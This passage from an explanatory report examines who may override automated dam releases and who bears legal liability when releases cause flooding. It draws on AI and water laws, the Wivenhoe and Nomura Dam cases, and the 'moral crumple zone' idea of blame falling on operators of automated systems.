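| Montana's bill as introduced | The deployer | Within a reasonable time | It never became law |
| Montana's 2025 law | Nobody | No requirement | The act names no enforcer |
| The joint guidance | Operators and engineers, especially for critical actions | Before important actions or when a safety limit is reached | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
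| NIST's framework | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Nobody, because it is voluntary |

None of these rules specifies which public body may override an automated release. Suppose a power company's controller is releasing water from a dam, and the regional water authority learns that people are stranded downstream. The EU's AI Act requires the company to have someone who can stop the controller, but it doesn't authorize the water authority to give that person orders. A market surveillance authority can order corrections to a dangerous AI product or take it off the market, but that power doesn't extend to setting a river's flow. The water authority's right to intervene must come from the law on dams, water or emergencies.

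The time allowed for an override is also unsettled. Only Montana's introduced bill mentioned time, and its term "reasonable" would have left the owner or, after an accident, a court to decide how long an override could take.

The EU's AI Act has no rule for deciding whose stop command prevails when several owners share a system. If one AI coordinated dams with three different owners, the Act would require each owner to arrange oversight of its own use, and each could assign a person with the power to stop the AI. A stop at the upper dam might hold back water that operators of the lower dams were counting on, or send them more than they had prepared for.

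## Who is held responsible when a release does harm?

Liability for a flood depends mostly on the ordinary law of negligence, property and public bodies, while AI laws determine who must supervise a system. In the cases below, people chose the releases or wrote the rules for them. No court in these cases ruled on a release chosen by AI, so any conclusions about software are inferences.

### What did the Wivenhoe manual require?

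Wivenhoe Dam, owned by the public authority Seqwater, stores drinking water for Brisbane, Australia, and holds back floods on the Brisbane River. In January 2011, four flood engineers directed releases under a manual that they had drafted and a state official had approved.

The manual put the safety of the dam first and keeping water out of urban areas second. Keeping low rural bridges open came third, ahead of ending the flood with a full reservoir. The engineers had to predict the reservoir's highest level and choose a strategy to match, as the New South Wales Court of Appeal explained in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021):

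| Strategy | Predicted highest level | Main aim | Flow limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 m | Limit disruption to rural life | Release of up to 1,900 m³/s |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Move from protecting bridges to protecting the city | 3,500 m³/s at Lowood, downstream |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Protect urban areas | 4,000 m³/s at Moggill, just above the city |
| W4 | Above 74 m | Protect the dam | No fixed limit |

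The reservoir is full for water supply at 67.0 metres. Above about 75.7 metres, the first of three erodible sections in an auxiliary spillway washes away, and nobody can then stop the flow through it until the level falls back to 67 metres.

The manual set no minimum release for any strategy, so the engineers had a lot of discretion. They also had to choose between forecasts, because the manual called for the "best forecast rainfall" without specifying which forecast that was. One-day forecasts were the most accurate, but water released from the dam takes about 16 hours to reach Moggill, so longer forecasts were also useful. Four-day forecasts were much less precise. For January 8, experts at the trial estimated the next four days' inflow at between 468 million and 1,048 million cubic metres. The reservoir could take 910 million as it rose from 67 to 74 metres.

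### What did the engineers do?

| January 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | With the level at 67.1 m, the engineer on duty ends operations for a December flood |
| 7 January, 16:00 | The engineers start opening the gates for a new flood, at 68.06 m |
| 8 January, 08:00 | The level reaches 68.52 m, but releases stay at about 1,200 to 1,300 m³/s to keep two bridges open |
| 9 January, 15:30 | The four engineers confer and decide to hold the release at about 1,400 m³/s |
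| 10 January, 08:00 | Inflow reaches 10,100 m³/s, while the release is just over 1,900 |
| 11 January, 13:00 | Inflow peaks at about 11,600 m³/s |
| 11 January, 19:00 | The release peaks at about 7,460 m³/s, with the level near 75 m |

Water from the dam made up between 39 and 51 percent of the peak flow at Moggill, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' summary of *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). Parts of Brisbane would still have flooded if the dam had released nothing, but fewer properties would have been under water.

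### Why did the trial judge find negligence?

A flooded sporting goods store, Rodriguez & Sons, sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. It argued that the engineers should have released more water before the heaviest rain, to leave room for it.

The trial judge agreed, finding that the engineers had based releases on rain that had already fallen, when the manual required them to use forecasts, and had put protecting bridges ahead of protecting the city. The Supreme Court described these as "systemic failures to apply the Manual", not reasonable mistakes made under pressure. It accepted three simulations by the plaintiff's expert as examples of what a competent engineer would have done. The store did not flood in the simulation the court used to decide what the negligence had caused.

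The engineers didn't have to pay. Each employer was liable for its own staff. Two of the engineers worked for Seqwater, one for the state of Queensland, and the senior engineer for SunWater, which Seqwater had hired for flood management. The judge assigned 50 percent of the liability to Seqwater, 30 percent to SunWater and 20 percent to the state.

SunWater and the state then settled. A judge approved the agreement on May 4, 2021, according to Maurice Blackburn, the plaintiffs' law firm, and only Seqwater continued with an appeal.

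### Why did the appeal court reverse the finding?

In September 2021, the Court of Appeal dismissed the case against Seqwater. It agreed that the engineers had to consider forecasts, including the four-day ones, but disagreed about how they should have predicted the reservoir's highest level.

The trial judge had read the manual as requiring the engineers to assume, when predicting the dam's level, that no water would leave it. Otherwise, the judge thought, the reasoning would be circular, because the predicted level would depend on the release, the release on the strategy, and the strategy on the predicted level. The appeal judges did not think circularity was a problem, because the engineers were meant to repeat the calculation throughout the flood and could include the current release each time.

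The two readings can give very different answers. If 500 m³/s flows into a reservoir at 67 metres for four days, the total is:

500 × 86,400 × 4 = 172.8 million m³

An inflow of 171 million cubic metres would raise the level from 67 to 68.5 metres, so on the trial judge's reading the engineers must make the city their main concern. But if they are also releasing 500 m³/s, the level doesn't rise at all, and on the appeal court's reading they can concentrate on the bridges. A programmer automating the manual would have had to choose between these readings.

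This point undermined most of the case, because all the expert's simulations assumed no releases. Without that assumption, the evidence didn't establish that any competent engineer would have released more on the days in dispute.

The court also applied a more lenient legal test. Section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act protects a public authority unless its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with the same functions could properly consider it reasonable. The judges compared this with the ordinary test of reasonable care:

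| Conduct | Ordinary test | Public authority test |
|---|---|---|
| The right course, even though harm was foreseeable | Not liable | Not liable |
| An error of judgement, but not an unreasonable one | Not liable | Not liable |
| Something a reasonable person taking precautions wouldn't have done | Liable | Not liable |
| Something no such authority could properly consider reasonable | Liable | Liable |

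One of Seqwater's engineers accepted at trial that by 11:00 on January 9, the only reasonable decision was to release more water. The appeal judges agreed that releases should have increased before that afternoon's meeting. But the engineer had followed the senior engineer's strategy and waited for the group to confer, and the judges didn't consider that unreasonable enough to make Seqwater liable.

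The court didn't decide whether the senior engineer's own conduct met the test, because the engineer's employer, SunWater, had settled. An AI system that set the strategy could leave a similar gap in responsibility. Operators might argue that they had reasonably followed the system, as the junior engineers had followed their senior colleague, but the software would have no employer who could be held liable for it. A court would then probably examine the owner's decision to rely on the software. A private dam company couldn't use section 36 and would normally have to meet the ordinary test.

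### Is following the manual a defence?

Following the Wivenhoe manual was only a partial defence. A separate Queensland law protected an owner who observed an approved flood manual from liability, which passed to the state, but only for acts done "honestly and without negligence". Both courts also held that departing from the manual wasn't automatically negligent.

By the same reasoning, an owner couldn't defend a release just by proving that the software followed every coded rule, because someone might still have been careless in leaving it running with a faulty gauge. Even if the software broke a rule, the claimant would have to prove that the owner's conduct fell below the legal standard.

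To depart from the manual's procedures, the senior engineer had to try to reach Seqwater's chairperson and the head of a state department. Nobody did so in January 2011. A program could alert those two people, but it couldn't take responsibility for the decision, so the owner would still need to name a person to justify a departure. The American rule that an owner must explain an emergency deviation in writing the same day has the same practical effect.

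The trial also showed how much depends on records. The engineers remembered little of their reasoning beyond what was in their situation reports and saved model runs, and the trial judge dismissed much of their testimony as self-justifying reconstruction. An explanation that a language model wrote after a flood would have the same weakness. A useful log would record, at the time of each decision:

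- the water levels, flows and forecasts available, and when each arrived
- the version of the software and the limits in force
- the release it proposed and any alternatives it rejected
- who approved, changed or refused the proposal, and why

Recording when information arrived helps keep reviewers from blaming operators for not acting on what they didn't yet know. At Wivenhoe, a four-day forecast dated 10 pm reached the engineers at about 6 am the next day. A log with only the 10 pm time would make it look as if they had ignored the forecast for eight hours.

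### What happened at Nomura Dam?

At Nomura Dam in Japan, the dispute was about the rule itself and the warnings. In July 2018, managers there and at Kanogawa Dam downstream switched to an exceptional operation that matches the release to the inflow. Nomura's release peaked at about 1,800 m³/s. Five people died below Nomura and three below Kanogawa, according to *2018年夏の西日本豪雨 洪水防止ダム8基が機能喪失* (2019), a leaflet by a campaign group critical of dams. The group blames the releases for the deaths, although releases under this operation don't exceed the peak inflow.

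The warnings didn't work well. Many people said they hadn't heard the sirens and loudspeakers, which were mainly meant to warn people using the river, not those living beside it. An extract from the official review published by Ehime Prefecture (愛媛県), *野村ダム・鹿野川ダムの操作に関わる情報提供等に関する検証等の場（とりまとめ）抜粋*, distinguishes between sending a message and getting it across. The review also found that information about the dams may not have led directly to evacuation orders from the mayors.

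A 2020 agreement with water users lets Nomura Dam's managers lower the reservoir before a storm. This raises the space available for floods from 3.5 million to 7.61 million cubic metres, according to the land ministry's Shikoku bureau (国土交通省四国地方整備局), in *野村ダム改良事業の概要* (2023). With an inflow of 1,800 m³/s and a release of 1,000 m³/s, the old space would fill in about 73 minutes and the new space in about 2 hours 39 minutes.

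The release rule changed on June 1, 2024, after work on levees and the riverbed allowed the river to carry more water. By letting more through early, the dam saves space for the peak, as the land ministry (国土交通省) explains in *野村ダム・鹿野川ダムの操作ルールが変わります* (2024). A notice to residents, *住民のみなさまへ大切なお知らせです*, gives the formula:

| Inflow at Nomura | Release |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 m³/s | The same as the inflow |
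| 500 to 1,130 m³/s | (inflow − 500) × 0.79 + 500 |
| Above 1,130 m³/s | 1,000 m³/s, until the inflow falls back to 1,000 |

If the water reaches 169.4 metres and managers predict that it will pass 170.2, they may raise the release until it matches the inflow. They sound sirens and make announcements roughly three hours and one hour beforehand.

A PLC could calculate the releases in the table. The exceptional release is harder to automate because it depends on a prediction and because "may" leaves the final choice open. A program that waited for certainty before acting would also use up the three hours' warning.

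Thirty-one residents sued the central and local governments for about 538 million yen, alleging that the operating procedures and the evacuation information were both faulty. The Matsuyama District Court rejected the claim on March 18, 2026, and the residents planned to appeal, according to Jiji Press' *Locals Lose Suit over Dam Discharges in Western Japan Rain Disaster* (2026).

Even with this ruling, Japanese public bodies can be held liable for how they run their gates. After a 2003 flood on the Saru River in Hokkaido, the river's manager lost a case involving the operation of a sluice gate. An appeal court upheld that result, according to the judgment published by Japan's courts (裁判所).

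### Who would share the blame for a software decision?

Sometimes a government has to pay even if nobody was careless. In April 2026, a US federal judge ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers was responsible for some of the flood damage around Houston during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The Corps had acted to prevent wider flooding, but its actions amounted to taking private property without compensation (Lee, 2026, *Army Corps made Texas flooding damage worse, federal judge says*). In such a case, it would probably matter little whether a person or a program had chosen the release.

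In a negligence case, it would matter who had controlled which part of the decision. The last column is inference:

| Party | What the cases show | If software chose or recommended the release |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The Wivenhoe appeal court found it hard to imagine Seqwater's share being below 50 percent if it were liable, because it alone held the licence to control releases | The owner would probably remain the main defendant, for choosing, testing and supervising the software |
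| Operator or engineer | The Wivenhoe plaintiffs sued the employers | An operator with no time or authority to refuse would have a strong defence. One who ignored a contradictory gauge would have a weaker one. |
| Software supplier | No supplier was a defendant at Wivenhoe, but SunWater was liable at trial as the senior engineer's employer | A supplier whose staff ran the system during a flood would resemble SunWater. One that only sold a program would be further from the decision. |
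| Regulator | At Wivenhoe, the state was liable at trial as an employer, not for approving the manual | Approving the software would probably be a weak basis for liability unless the regulator also directed the releases |

A Michigan ruling supports the last row, although it concerned a collapse rather than a release. Edenville Dam failed in 2020 after days of rain, destroying more than 100 homes. In April 2026, a judge cleared the state of liability (White, 2026, *Michigan is off the hook in lawsuit over 2020 dam collapse*). The state had granted a permit for the lake level but didn't directly control it, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

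A supplier's liability would also depend on its contract and on product law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person will generally have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the owner had entered the wrong channel limit, the program might have worked as designed, and the claim against its maker would be weak.

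### Does the nearest person take the blame?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little real control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator can end up protecting the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame.

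The Wivenhoe case fits this poorly. The engineers had real control over the gates and had drafted the rules themselves. Their reputations suffered, since the trial judge called two of them unreliable witnesses, but the legal claims were against their employers. The appeal court also took account of how little freedom a junior engineer had, asking "What was Mr Malone to do?" about the one who had followed the senior engineer's strategy.

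The Nomura case doesn't fit either, because the residents sued the governments, not the people who operated the dam. The 31 residents will get no damages unless an appeal succeeds, which is a different problem from an operator being blamed unfairly.

Metro Vancouver blamed the fatal release at Cleveland Dam on a programming error and later dismissed three employees. The dismissals don't prove that the wrong people took the blame, because someone who programs a gate has much more control over it than an operator who has minutes to react. They also don't settle Metro Vancouver's legal responsibility as the dam's owner. Nobody at the controls that afternoon could have corrected the owner's earlier decision not to install a public warning system.

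Elish's argument would apply much better to an operator who had to approve an AI's releases without an independent reading or the authority to refuse. The log would show a human approval for every release. In court, that lack of authority could count in the operator's favour, as it did for Seqwater's engineers, but it might not stop the owner from dismissing the operator.
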